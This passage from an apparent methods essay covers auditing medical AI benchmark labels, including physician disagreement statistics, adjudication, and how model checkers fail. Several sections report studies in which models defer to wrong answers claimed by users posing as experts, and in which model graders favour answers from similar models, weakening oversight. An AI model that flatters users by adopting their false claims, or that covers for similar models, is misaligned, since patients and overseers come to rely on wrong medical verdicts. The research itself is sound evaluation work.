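Kappa also depends on how common rejections are. If each physician had rejected 50 of the 100 items and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Physicians who review only flagged items, where faults are common, can therefore get a higher kappa than they would on the whole benchmark, even if their judgment is no better. A team should publish the full table along with kappa.

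Real reviews of medical answers can come close to the poor result in the example. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's reply met a given criterion. Most of the 29,511 cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases and judged the criterion met 77% of the time. If every case had two graders, these figures would give a kappa of just under 0.4.

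Sending only the contentious items to a second physician would be cheaper, but they are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one case with disagreement and one without, their best model using such features would rank them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predicting from a numerical representation of the whole text worked no better than guessing.

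A third physician is needed only when the first two disagree. If the verdict is pass or reject and the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, 1,000 items would need about 2,225 readings instead of 3,000, with the same majority verdicts. When there are more than two possible answers, the third physician may give an answer that differs from both, and the item then needs a discussion.

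### Settling conflicts

Physicians should submit their answers before they talk to each other. In the study by Menezes and colleagues, the two physicians in Singapore compared their responses before submitting them because of a misunderstanding. They agreed on all 98 of their verdicts on GPT-4. At the other seven hospitals, the physicians disagreed on 82 of 686 verdicts (12%), a rate that would have produced about 12 disagreements in Singapore. The Singapore pair may have corrected real mistakes, or one may have deferred to the other, but the record doesn't show which. LiveClin's two-stage review, in which one physician inspected another's work, has a similar drawback.

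In 8 of the 82 disagreements, one physician had overlooked something in the note, such as a history of COVID-19. In another 15, the physicians had given the same answer but disagreed on whether GPT-4's answer was close enough to it. Pointing out the overlooked passage in the first group and clarifying the grading rule in the second should resolve most of these 23 disagreements without a third opinion.

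The other 59 arose because the physicians drew different inferences. In 12 of them, the question asked for the patient's gender, and the physicians disagreed about whether that meant sex. In another 11, they made different assumptions about the age of a patient whose identifying details the hospital had removed. A vote would give these items an official answer, but the next physician could still read the question either way. Fixing them requires rewording the question or restoring the missing age.

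A third physician can resolve the remaining conflicts. This adjudicator should first answer the item blind, then see the competing answers and the reasons for them. The answers should be in random order, with nothing to show which came from a physician, a model or the old label. The adjudicator must also be free to reject them all, as the radiologists in the CT-RATE cleaning were.

Replacing unusually strict or lenient reviewers would probably do little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation remained after accounting for the physician and the criterion, so most of the variation came from the particular case or a physician's reaction to it.

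### When a physician may abstain

Reviewers need the option to abstain because some items have no answer. In the study by Menezes and colleagues, one note mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection, and the question was whether the patient still had it. One physician inferred that the infection was over. The other physician and GPT-4 answered that the patient's status was unknown. A form that offered only "yes" and "no" would have forced the second physician to guess, and that guess could have looked like agreement with the first.

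A reviewer may abstain because a scan is missing, because two treatments are equally good, or because the question is outside the reviewer's specialty. In the last case, the item may be sound, and another physician should review it. The form should list these reasons separately and ask what information would settle the question. It should ask before showing the label, as the MedQA relabelling did.

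Missing information is the more promising problem to fix. Borgohain and Mariathas used tags that other physicians had given part of HealthBench to mark the type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the odds were practically unchanged, at 1.01 times as high. This may be because physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Even so, missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better items.

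Physicians may also abstain to avoid a hard decision, especially if they know that every item they see is suspected of having an error. A team can test for this by mixing in sound items and counting how often the reviewers abstain on them.

### One right answer or a distribution of answers

Physicians sometimes disagree even when the item is complete and they have all read it carefully. The benchmark team can then choose one answer as the label, or store every answer with the share of physicians who gave it.

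Stutz and colleagues developed the second approach for dermatology in *Evaluating AI Systems under Uncertain Ground Truth* (2023). Several dermatologists ranked the possible diagnoses for each case by likelihood. The usual method turns these rankings into a single label. Stutz and colleagues instead estimated a probability for each diagnosis and found that the usual method made models look better than they were.

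Suppose two of three dermatologists think eczema is the most likely diagnosis and the third thinks psoriasis is. Under a majority label, a model that answers "eczema" gets one point and a model that answers "psoriasis" gets none. If the score is the share of dermatologists who chose the same diagnosis, the models get two-thirds and one-third of a point. No single answer can earn more than two-thirds, which reflects the doubt about the case.

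But three opinions are too few to estimate these shares precisely. If two out of three dermatologists chose eczema, the share of all dermatologists who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 94%. Stutz and colleagues therefore drew many sets of probabilities compatible with the dermatologists' lists, scored the model against each set and averaged the results. The spread of the scores shows how much a model's result depends on who happened to be on the panel.

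Uncertain labels also change what counts as a good score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of two doctors who disagree on whether a patient has a disease. A coin flip will always match one of them, so it performs about as well as either doctor. If a larger panel splits 60 to 40, a typical physician would match the majority label only 60% of the time. A model that scores 60% on such items may be as good as a physician, but the same score on undisputed items would be poor. Benchmarks should therefore report scores on disputed and undisputed items separately.

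This is possible only if the benchmark keeps each physician's answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared models with individual dermatologists on a public collection of skin photographs. All three dermatologists had judged the images usable in 318 cases, but the researchers had to reconstruct which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, which left only 78 cases. The dermatologists were less confident and agreed less in these 78 than in the 240 excluded cases, so the comparison covers an unusually difficult part of the collection.

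There is a good case for making physicians agree on one answer. Many disagreements come from mistakes, and a distribution of their answers would count those mistakes as legitimate opinions. If one of three physicians mistook haemoglobin for albumin, as GPT-4 did in MedCalc-Bench, a model that made the same mistake would earn a third of a point. A discussion would quickly expose the error. A single label also gives a score that is easy to understand, and a physician treating a patient has to settle on one course of action.

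The argument against consensus is that agreement can be artificial. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses the classification of bone marrow cells, where expert readers disagree often enough to change some diagnoses. A majority vote gives a borderline cell the same definite label as an obvious one, so later users of the dataset can't tell them apart. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar pattern in breast biopsies, where pathologists agreed on 75.3% of diagnoses overall but only 48% of the borderline ones. A panel that discusses its answers may also adopt the view of its most senior member.

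Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of disagreement. Physicians should discuss an item to remove misreadings, arithmetic mistakes and unclear wording. If they then agree, the benchmark should give the item one label. If they still disagree, as they did on many of the dilemmas in the study by Chandak and colleagues, the benchmark should store the distribution of their answers. In either case, it should also keep the original blind answers so that others can see whether the physicians agreed before the discussion.

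## When models agree with a wrong label

Most triage rules send physicians the items where a model's answer conflicts with the label. If every model that checks a wrong label accepts it, the item passes as sound and no physician reviews it. This false agreement can happen because seeing the label biases the model towards it, because the model memorised the label in training, because it makes the same mistake as the label's author, or because it answers an unanswerable question instead of flagging it. A remedy for one cause may not work for another. For instance, hiding the label doesn't help if the model has memorised it.

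### The MedQA items that nobody traced

Liu and colleagues' audit of MedQA shows how a wrong label can go unnoticed when a model agrees with it. They ran OpenAI's o1 on all 1,273 test items and checked only the 63 where its answer differed from the label, looking each one up on the study site it came from. Fourteen lacked a necessary figure, and the sites had since reworded another 12 to remove an ambiguity. Liu and colleagues attributed the other 37 mismatches to errors by o1.

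Faults in the benchmark caused 26 of o1's 63 apparent mistakes (41%). But the team did not check the 1,210 items on which o1 matched the label. Those would include any item on which o1 and the label made the same mistake, and any unanswerable question on which o1 happened to pick the labelled option.

The 2024 relabelling allows an estimate of how many faulty items that could be. Its physicians unanimously judged about 94 items unfit. Even if all 63 of o1's misses were among them, o1 would have matched the label on at least 31 unfit items. If only the 26 misses traced to faults were among them, it would have matched on 68. Both numbers are rough, because the two studies defined faults differently and the physicians may have rejected some good items.

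Neither o1 nor another OpenAI model, o3-mini, pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 faulty items. In one of these items, a patient's pressure-volume loop "is shown" beside a normal one, but the benchmark contains neither. GPT-5.2-pro, a model from December 2025, flagged six of the 26, five for missing figures and one for ambiguity. With so few items, its true rate could be from about 11% to 42%. The team had asked the models only to answer and explain, so the models might raise more objections if told directly to look for faults.

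A model that answers every question will sometimes match the label by luck. If a missing scan leaves two of four options plausible, a guess between them matches the label half the time, and blind recomputation counts each match as confirming the label. Lucky matches are rarer in a benchmark like MedCalc-Bench, where most answers are numbers.

### Going along with a visible label

Researchers have mostly studied deference by telling a model that a user favours a wrong answer. A reference label is a similar hint, especially if the prompt presents it as a physician's answer.

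In an early test, *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gave three small models 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research, each with a wrong answer from a simulated physician. Llama 2 scored about 80% without the physician's answers and between 14% and 57% with them, depending on the example conversations in the prompt. When the physician also gave a plausible explanation, Llama 2 scored at most 5%.

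Mistral was partly just contradicting the physician, which is no more useful in a checker than just agreeing. It seemed far more robust because it scored 85% to 95% against the bare wrong answers, but when the physician was always right, it scored only 43% to 70%, well below the 84% it scored alone.

In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026) tested models on MedQA by adding "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong option to each question, once for each wrong option. In another version, the user also claimed to be a medical expert. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

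| Model | Plain suggestion | Suggestion from an "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.5 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.2 | 19.8 |

The claim of expertise caused most of the effect, which was much weaker when the team moved that claim into the model's general instructions and left only the plain suggestion beside the question. A prompt for a label-visible audit should therefore present the label as an answer that may be wrong, without mentioning who wrote it.

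The timing of the hint matters too. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open models, using 500 medical questions and physician-checked false claims. The models adopted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question, and in 7.0% when it came as a challenge to a correct answer they had already given. The rate was 9.0% when the challenge was attributed to a physician and 5.1% when it was attributed to a layperson. Challenging a model checker's objections during an audit could therefore lead it to withdraw some sound ones.

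Models don't always follow the answer they are given, though. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to general questions with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade other answers strictly against them. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, Llama 3.3 70B's grading accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. GPT-5 followed its instructions much better, and its accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

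Ignoring the reference is a fault in grading but useful in an audit, because a model that relies on its own knowledge can reject a wrong label. However, when the wrong reference matched the model's own answer, the model graded almost as accurately as it did with the original reference. Nothing in the item then gave it a reason to reject the reference, and an auditor with the same mistaken belief would have no reason to object to a wrong label either.

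### Remembering the label

MedQA has been public since 2020, so current models may have trained on its questions and labels. A model that has memorised a wrong label can reproduce it even when the label is hidden, and the match would then be mistaken for independent support in blind recomputation.

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), a small image classifier was trained on pictures that people had labelled, often wrongly. By the end of training, it predicted 99% of the wrong labels. From a pair of labels, one wrong and one right, a test on the finished model could still identify the wrong one 96.5% of the time. A simpler measure, based on how strongly the model preferred the given label, did almost as well (96.0%).

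That classifier was trained on the same pictures 40 times. A language model may be trained on an exam question only a few times among vast amounts of other text, so it may memorise much less. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained two very small language models on test items, in three passes over 1,200 training records. Its measure of memorisation hardly differed between the items a model had trained on and other items from the same test (+0.018 for one model and −0.005 for the other). However, training on an item can also help with related items, which makes memorisation hard to detect by comparing items within a benchmark.

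Another approach is to compare models' accuracy on published and new questions. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave five models 50 questions from a published review book and 50 that experts had just written. Accuracy on the new questions was only 1.4 points lower (90% confidence interval, 4.1 points lower to 1.3 higher). But the models answered 97.7% of all questions correctly, so memorisation could have raised the scores only slightly. A model that had memorised a few wrong labels could also score equally well on both sets.

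Unusual numerical labels would make a better test. The MedCalc-Bench item that uses haemoglobin in place of albumin has the label −2.75. A model that gives this answer has either made the same mistake or memorised the label, and its written working could help show which.

### Sharing a mistake

A model can also arrive at a wrong label by itself if its answer rests on the same misconception as the item author's. Adding other models to the audit won't help if their answers rest on it too. This is an example of correlated error, the tendency of several checkers to make the same mistake on the same item.

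*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

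Some of these shared "errors" may be correct answers to badly labelled questions. Both leaderboards draw on MMLU, where Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions are faulty. Two models that both give the right answer to a mislabelled question are scored as making the same mistake. This would raise measured agreement most for the best models, because faulty questions account for a larger share of their recorded errors. Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since weaker models with many more real mistakes also agreed more than chance would predict.

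Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are both right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

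The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With four options and 90% accuracy, both models are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 1%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, CAPA is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option rather than just their final choices.

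By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers without a reference answer, and the graders favoured models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

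The medical evidence is more limited. In the genetics test by Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues, models made errors on only 12 of the 100 questions. Five of these questions had at least two wrong answers, and on each of the five, all the wrong answers were the same option. The errors clustered in multistep probability calculations and in facts that had changed over time, where labels are also likely to be wrong. Some of the repeated errors came from one model making the same mistake in English and in Turkish, so they are weaker evidence than if different models had agreed on all five questions.

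A different genetics test, *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, found more variety in the models' errors. On 233 questions, GPT-5.1 made five errors, Claude Opus 4.5 made eight and Gemini 3 Pro made nine, and Claude and Gemini tended to miss different questions. Both studies recorded too few errors to establish how much the errors of today's models overlap in medicine.

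Models can agree with each other about as closely as physicians do, yet give different answers from the physicians. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of three models from 2024 and five physicians on 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' rights. Agreement (kappa) was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models, but only 0 to 0.32 between each model and the physicians' majority. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the question is whether the surgeon can go ahead with a non-emergency operation. Gemini answered yes, but changed its answer when a reworded question asked whether the surgeon had the necessary consent.

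### What a majority is worth

A vote gives less protection against wrong labels when the checkers' errors are correlated. Suppose five checkers judge a wrong label, and each has a 20% chance of accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four accept it is about 0.7%, by the same formula as for the MedCalc-Bench votes. If they always err together, the chance is 20%, and the extra four checkers add nothing. Real models are somewhere in between. The middle row of the table shows the case where all five accept the same 10% of wrong labels and err independently on the rest, at a rate that keeps each checker's total at 20%.

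| How the five checkers err | At least four accept a wrong label | Wrong labels accepted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 7 |
| Half of each checker's errors shared by all | 10.1% | 101 |
| Always together | 20% | 200 |

Nearly all the wrong labels that pass in the middle row are shared traps, so requiring all five votes would hardly change the result. The re-audit of MedCalc-Bench used five runs of a single model, and those runs probably share more of their errors than five different models would.

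Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss for nine models from seven companies. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6.

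All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. A third of the items were among those that most divided the human labellers, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Results should be better on a benchmark with clear answers, but contested medical items also have several defensible readings.

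How far agreement between models can be trusted depends on the material. *CausalVerify* (2026) used models' votes to label research papers, and a person then labelled some of the papers without seeing the votes. Among papers with a consensus label from the models, the person's label matched it on 18 of 25 for the type of method and 10 of 21 for the direction of the effect. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 software security tasks on which two rounds of model review had agreed, and changed only two labels. Reviewers can run a program or compare its versions, so checking it takes less interpretation than checking a research paper or a patient's notes.

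### Overturning a correct label

When several models choose the same wrong answer, they can also make a correct label look wrong, because their agreement seems like strong evidence against it. In the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, for example, all twelve models contradicted 42 labels that appeared to be correct.

Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, found the same pattern in questions about images. On 134 of 1,500 items, all readable answers from three models agreed on an option other than the labelled one. The researchers treated these items only as candidates for human review. When two models were both wrong according to the label, they picked the same option 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the answers across items reduced this to about 26%.

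Suppose a benchmark has 950 correct and 50 wrong labels, and its builders replace a label whenever all their models agree on another answer. This corrects 40 of the wrong labels, but the models also agree on a wrong answer for 2% of the correctly labeled items, so 19 correct labels are replaced with wrong ones. The number of wrong labels falls from 50 to 29. However, the 19 new errors match the answers all the models give, so another audit by the same models would accept them. A human reviewer should therefore confirm each replacement.

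Asking a model to reconsider is a poor way to tell the two situations apart. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, researchers asked "Are you sure?" after each of 376 answers. Four models each changed 15 to 30 answers. The best result was a net gain of one correct answer, and two models ended up with two fewer.

### Hiding the label and mixing models

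Hiding the label removes the most direct cause of deference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a related step, having a model answer a question itself before judging someone else's answer. Models are usually better at recognising correct answers than at catching wrong ones. Answering first helped them catch wrong answers when they knew the right one, but it made their judgements worse when their own answer was wrong, because they then marked down correct answers that differed from theirs.

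Hiding the label from the model prevents some false agreement but causes more false objections. This tradeoff is usually good if physicians review the objections, and bad if software replaces the labels automatically. Hiding the label doesn't prevent false agreement caused by memorised labels or shared misconceptions.

The label also has to stay hidden from the software around the model. An early version of the audit program by Degtiarev and colleagues filled in some of the models' answers from the labels. After they fixed this, the number of unanimous conflicts rose elevenfold.

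Using models from different companies is the usual protection against shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well it works with 15 open models from five families. Their formula gives the rate at which two checkers both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of the false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 4.2%.

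When the researchers used a simple statistical tool to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In the example, where each checker has a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate to 5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. In the actual tests, mixing families reduced false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one reading method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

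A benchmark team should therefore choose accurate checkers first and add variety second. A weaker model from another company may disagree more often simply because it makes more mistakes. A calculator script or a search of the original source adds more variety than another language model, because it doesn't rely on the same learned associations.

### Planting known errors

An audit may find few errors because the benchmark has few or because the audit misses them. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that the reported numbers look the same in both cases. A team can find out which is true by planting errors in items that physicians have verified and counting how many the checker finds. Degtiarev and colleagues would probably have noticed the fault in their program this way, since the fault would have hidden many of the planted errors too.

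If a checker finds 80 of 100 planted errors, its recall for errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. The team should also include untouched items to measure false alarms. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) used this design with 929 correct and 929 incorrect solutions to maths problems. It found that models became more lenient when the conversation already contained earlier checks and repairs, so the team should check each medical item in a fresh session.

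The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A label swapped for a random option is easier to notice than a plausible second choice, an outdated threshold or a missing sentence, such as the one about tetany left out of the MedQA item on the infant with a heart murmur.

Planting errors in a famous benchmark will also make a model that has memorised the original labels look much better than it is. The model will flag a planted label because it differs from the memorised one, even if the model can't work out the answer, but it will miss the benchmark's real errors because they match what it memorised. Planted errors therefore belong in unpublished items, or in cases that a physician has changed so that the correct answer changes too. Even then, the test provides little evidence about mistakes that the checker shares with the label's author, because the team plants only errors that it can recognise.

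Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no verified labels. They ask a model separately about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share that error. A benchmark team could similarly show a checker the same question several times, each time with a different option as the label. If the checker accepted two options, either it made a mistake or the question has two good answers.

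This check finds only contradictions. After the researchers corrected for a general tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the rest, at least one of the two models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers looked consistent.

### Requiring sources

A checker can also be required to support its verdict with a passage from a guideline, a paper or the patient's record, which gives it information that its training may have lacked or got wrong. In the trials by Ping and colleagues, when a false claim came with the question, models adopted it 3.7% of the time, or 1.3% if their instructions included the verified answer. When the claim came as a later challenge, including the answer lowered the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so models sometimes adopted a false claim even when given the right answer.

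A citation alone is not enough reason to accept a label. When the false claim came with the question, adding one invented article raised the rate at which models agreed from 2.0% to 2.5%, and citing several invented guidelines raised it to 3.1%. In later challenges, invented sources lowered the rate, perhaps because the models examined them more closely. If a label's explanation cites a study, software should fetch the study before the checker sees the claim, and someone should confirm that the quoted passage exists and applies to the patient. In CliniCARE-Bench, the clinicians read only what the models reported, so they could easily miss evidence that all the models had left out.

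Sources are most useful when they show what the question originally contained. Liu and colleagues found the missing chest scan and the sentence about tetany by comparing MedQA with the study sites, after o1 and o3-mini had answered both items without flagging a problem. The same comparison would work on any of the other 1,210 items whose original page still exists. It would find missing figures and changed wording even when every model's answer matched the label, and a person without medical training could do much of it.

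## Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

When physicians review only the flagged items in a benchmark, they learn how many flags are false alarms but not how many faulty items the checker missed. To estimate that number, physicians have to review a random sample of the unflagged items blind.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A man usually has a prostate biopsy only if his blood test is abnormal, so the biopsies reveal little about the cancers that the blood test misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

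Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 cancers it missed represent about 50. The 50 cancers found in patients with abnormal scans represent about 67. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

*One note in three* (2026) has the same gap. It counts errors in medical notes that AI scribes drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. Models found 618 errors. Two raters checked 33 of them and upheld 32, which limits the share of false alarms but does not show how many errors the models missed. The raters also saw 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected on a second look, and they endorsed all 13. Either the models were wrong to reject them or the raters tended to accept whatever they were shown.

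### The stratified estimate

Suppose a checker flags 150 of 1,000 items. Physicians review 100 of the flagged items, chosen at random, and find 60 faulty. They also review 100 of the 850 unflagged items, again chosen at random, and find 2 faulty. Pooling the reviews would give an error rate of 62 in 200, or 31%. That is far too high, because half of the reviews were of flagged items, which make up only 15% of the benchmark.

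The stratified estimate weights each group's error rate by the group's size:

faulty items = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each sample that physicians found faulty.

| Group | Items | Reviewed | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Unflagged | 850 | 100 | 2 | 17 |
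| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 62 | 107 |

About 107 items are faulty, and the checker missed 17 of them. Its recall is 90 out of 107, or 84%.

Inaccurate flags make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same method to a model's answers, grouped by how confident the model was. Reviewers choose answers at random within each group and weight the results, so the estimate is valid even if the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

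The items for review need to be chosen at random, because the reviews alone prove very little about the total number of faulty items. In the example, physicians have seen 62 faulty items and 138 sound ones, so the true number of faulty items could be anything from 62 to 862. The extremes are implausible only if the sample is random, so items that physicians pick themselves, or that users complain about, can't be used for this estimate.

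A team can also split the unflagged items into groups and sample some more heavily than others, as long as it weights each group's error rate by the group's size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* did this with 1,400 software security tasks on which two rounds of model review had agreed. Reviewers checked 90 of them and found two wrong labels, both among the 25 they had checked from a group of 149. This suggests about 12 wrong labels in that group, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The unweighted rate, 2 in 90, is 2.2%.

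Physicians should get the flagged and unflagged items in one shuffled list, because they may check an item less carefully if they know it has already passed a check.

### How precise the estimate is

The estimate of 17 missed errors is based on only 2 faulty items in a sample of 100 unflagged ones. The true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7% (95% confidence interval), which means about 5 to 60 missed errors and a recall between 60% and 95% for the checker. The flagged group adds less uncertainty because physicians have already reviewed two-thirds of it, so extra physician time should go to the unflagged items. Reviewing 300 more of them would take about 21 hours at 255 seconds each and, if the error rate stayed at 2%, would narrow the range to roughly 10 to 30 missed errors.

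If the physicians had found no faulty items among the 100, the estimate would be zero, but some errors could still remain. When a share p of the unflagged items is faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3%, so a higher rate is unlikely. In general, the upper limit is about 3/n for n reviews without an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. If none comes to harm, the risk is low but not zero.

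With a limit of 3%, up to about 25 of the 850 unflagged items could contain errors. That is a lot for a benchmark like MedQA, where the best models now miss only about 5% of the items. To lower the limit to 1%, physicians would have to review 300 items without finding an error.

A checker's recall can change sharply with a single missed error. Cronin and Vickers re-examined a study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the decisive examination. The study found no cases that the swab had missed and reported that the swab caught 100% of cases. One missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

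Medical audits have the same difficulty. In the study by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, the clinician rejected 10 of 60 items. With a strict threshold, Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged 9 of those 10, but also 17 of the 50 items the clinician accepted. With only ten rejected items, its true recall could be from about 60% to 98%.

Measuring the error rate of a whole dataset precisely takes many more reviews. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested sampling methods on 30,908 images, of which 8.09% had wrong labels. Its two methods typically needed 1,394 and 1,539 reviews to reach a margin of error of two percentage points. A simple random sample with a size fixed in advance would need about 750. The paper's methods need more because they let a team check the result after every review and stop once it is precise enough.

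All these margins assume that the physicians are right, which is risky for unflagged items because nearly all of them are sound. If a physician wrongly rejects one sound item in 50, a sample of 100 will appear to contain about two errors even if the checker missed nothing. Every unflagged item that a physician rejects therefore needs a second opinion.

### Cardiology claims that a verifier had accepted

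*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* applies this method to the claims about heart disease that its verifier had accepted. The team drew 300 of these claims and had a second model, GPT-5.4, judge them again. An internist then reviewed 100 of the 300 blind: all 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and 89 chosen at random from the other 289.

| GPT-5.4's verdict on the accepted claim | Share of the 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
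|---|---|---|---|
| Not disputed | 96.3% | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Disputed | 3.7% | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

The weighted miss rate is 0.963 × 2.2% + 0.037 × 27.3%, or about 3.2% (95% confidence interval, 0.7% to 6.7%). Pooling without the weights would give 5%. According to the paper, pooling would overstate the rate about threefold, but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%.

Even with a miss rate of 3.2% among accepted claims, the verifier can miss most of the errors. At that rate, about 452 of the 14,274 claims that the system accepted in total would be wrong (range 95 to 963). The system flagged 606 claims on the first pass, and 284 of those were real errors. If both counts refer to the first pass, the verifier caught about 284 of 736 errors, or 39% (range 23% to 75%). The paper reports that three runs together caught 71% to 80% of the errors, but those percentages are based only on errors that the system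 flagged at least once.

The design would work as well for benchmark labels. A team could run a second checker on the unflagged items, then have physicians review every item it disputes and a random sample of the rest. Disputed claims were about twelve times as likely to be wrong as the others, so reviewing them finds more errors in the same amount of physician time. The random sample includes items that both checkers accepted, so it can also reveal mistakes they share.

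The 3.2% estimate doesn't apply to medical benchmarks, because it depends on how many errors the answers contained and how good the verifier was. A verifier can usually settle a claim about a guideline by reading the relevant passage, but a benchmark item may lack a scan or have two defensible answers. The estimate also relies on the judgment of one internist, who had approved the study's questions. Two of the five errors were the same wrong heart rate threshold in different answers, so the interval may understate the uncertainty.

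### Labels that 21 checkers had accepted

An online shopping dataset shows how such a sample can change the reported accuracy of labels. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) created 12,726 items to test whether a product description supports a stated property, such as the colour silver. Software generated the labels. Seven models then judged each item with three different prompts, giving 21 votes per item.

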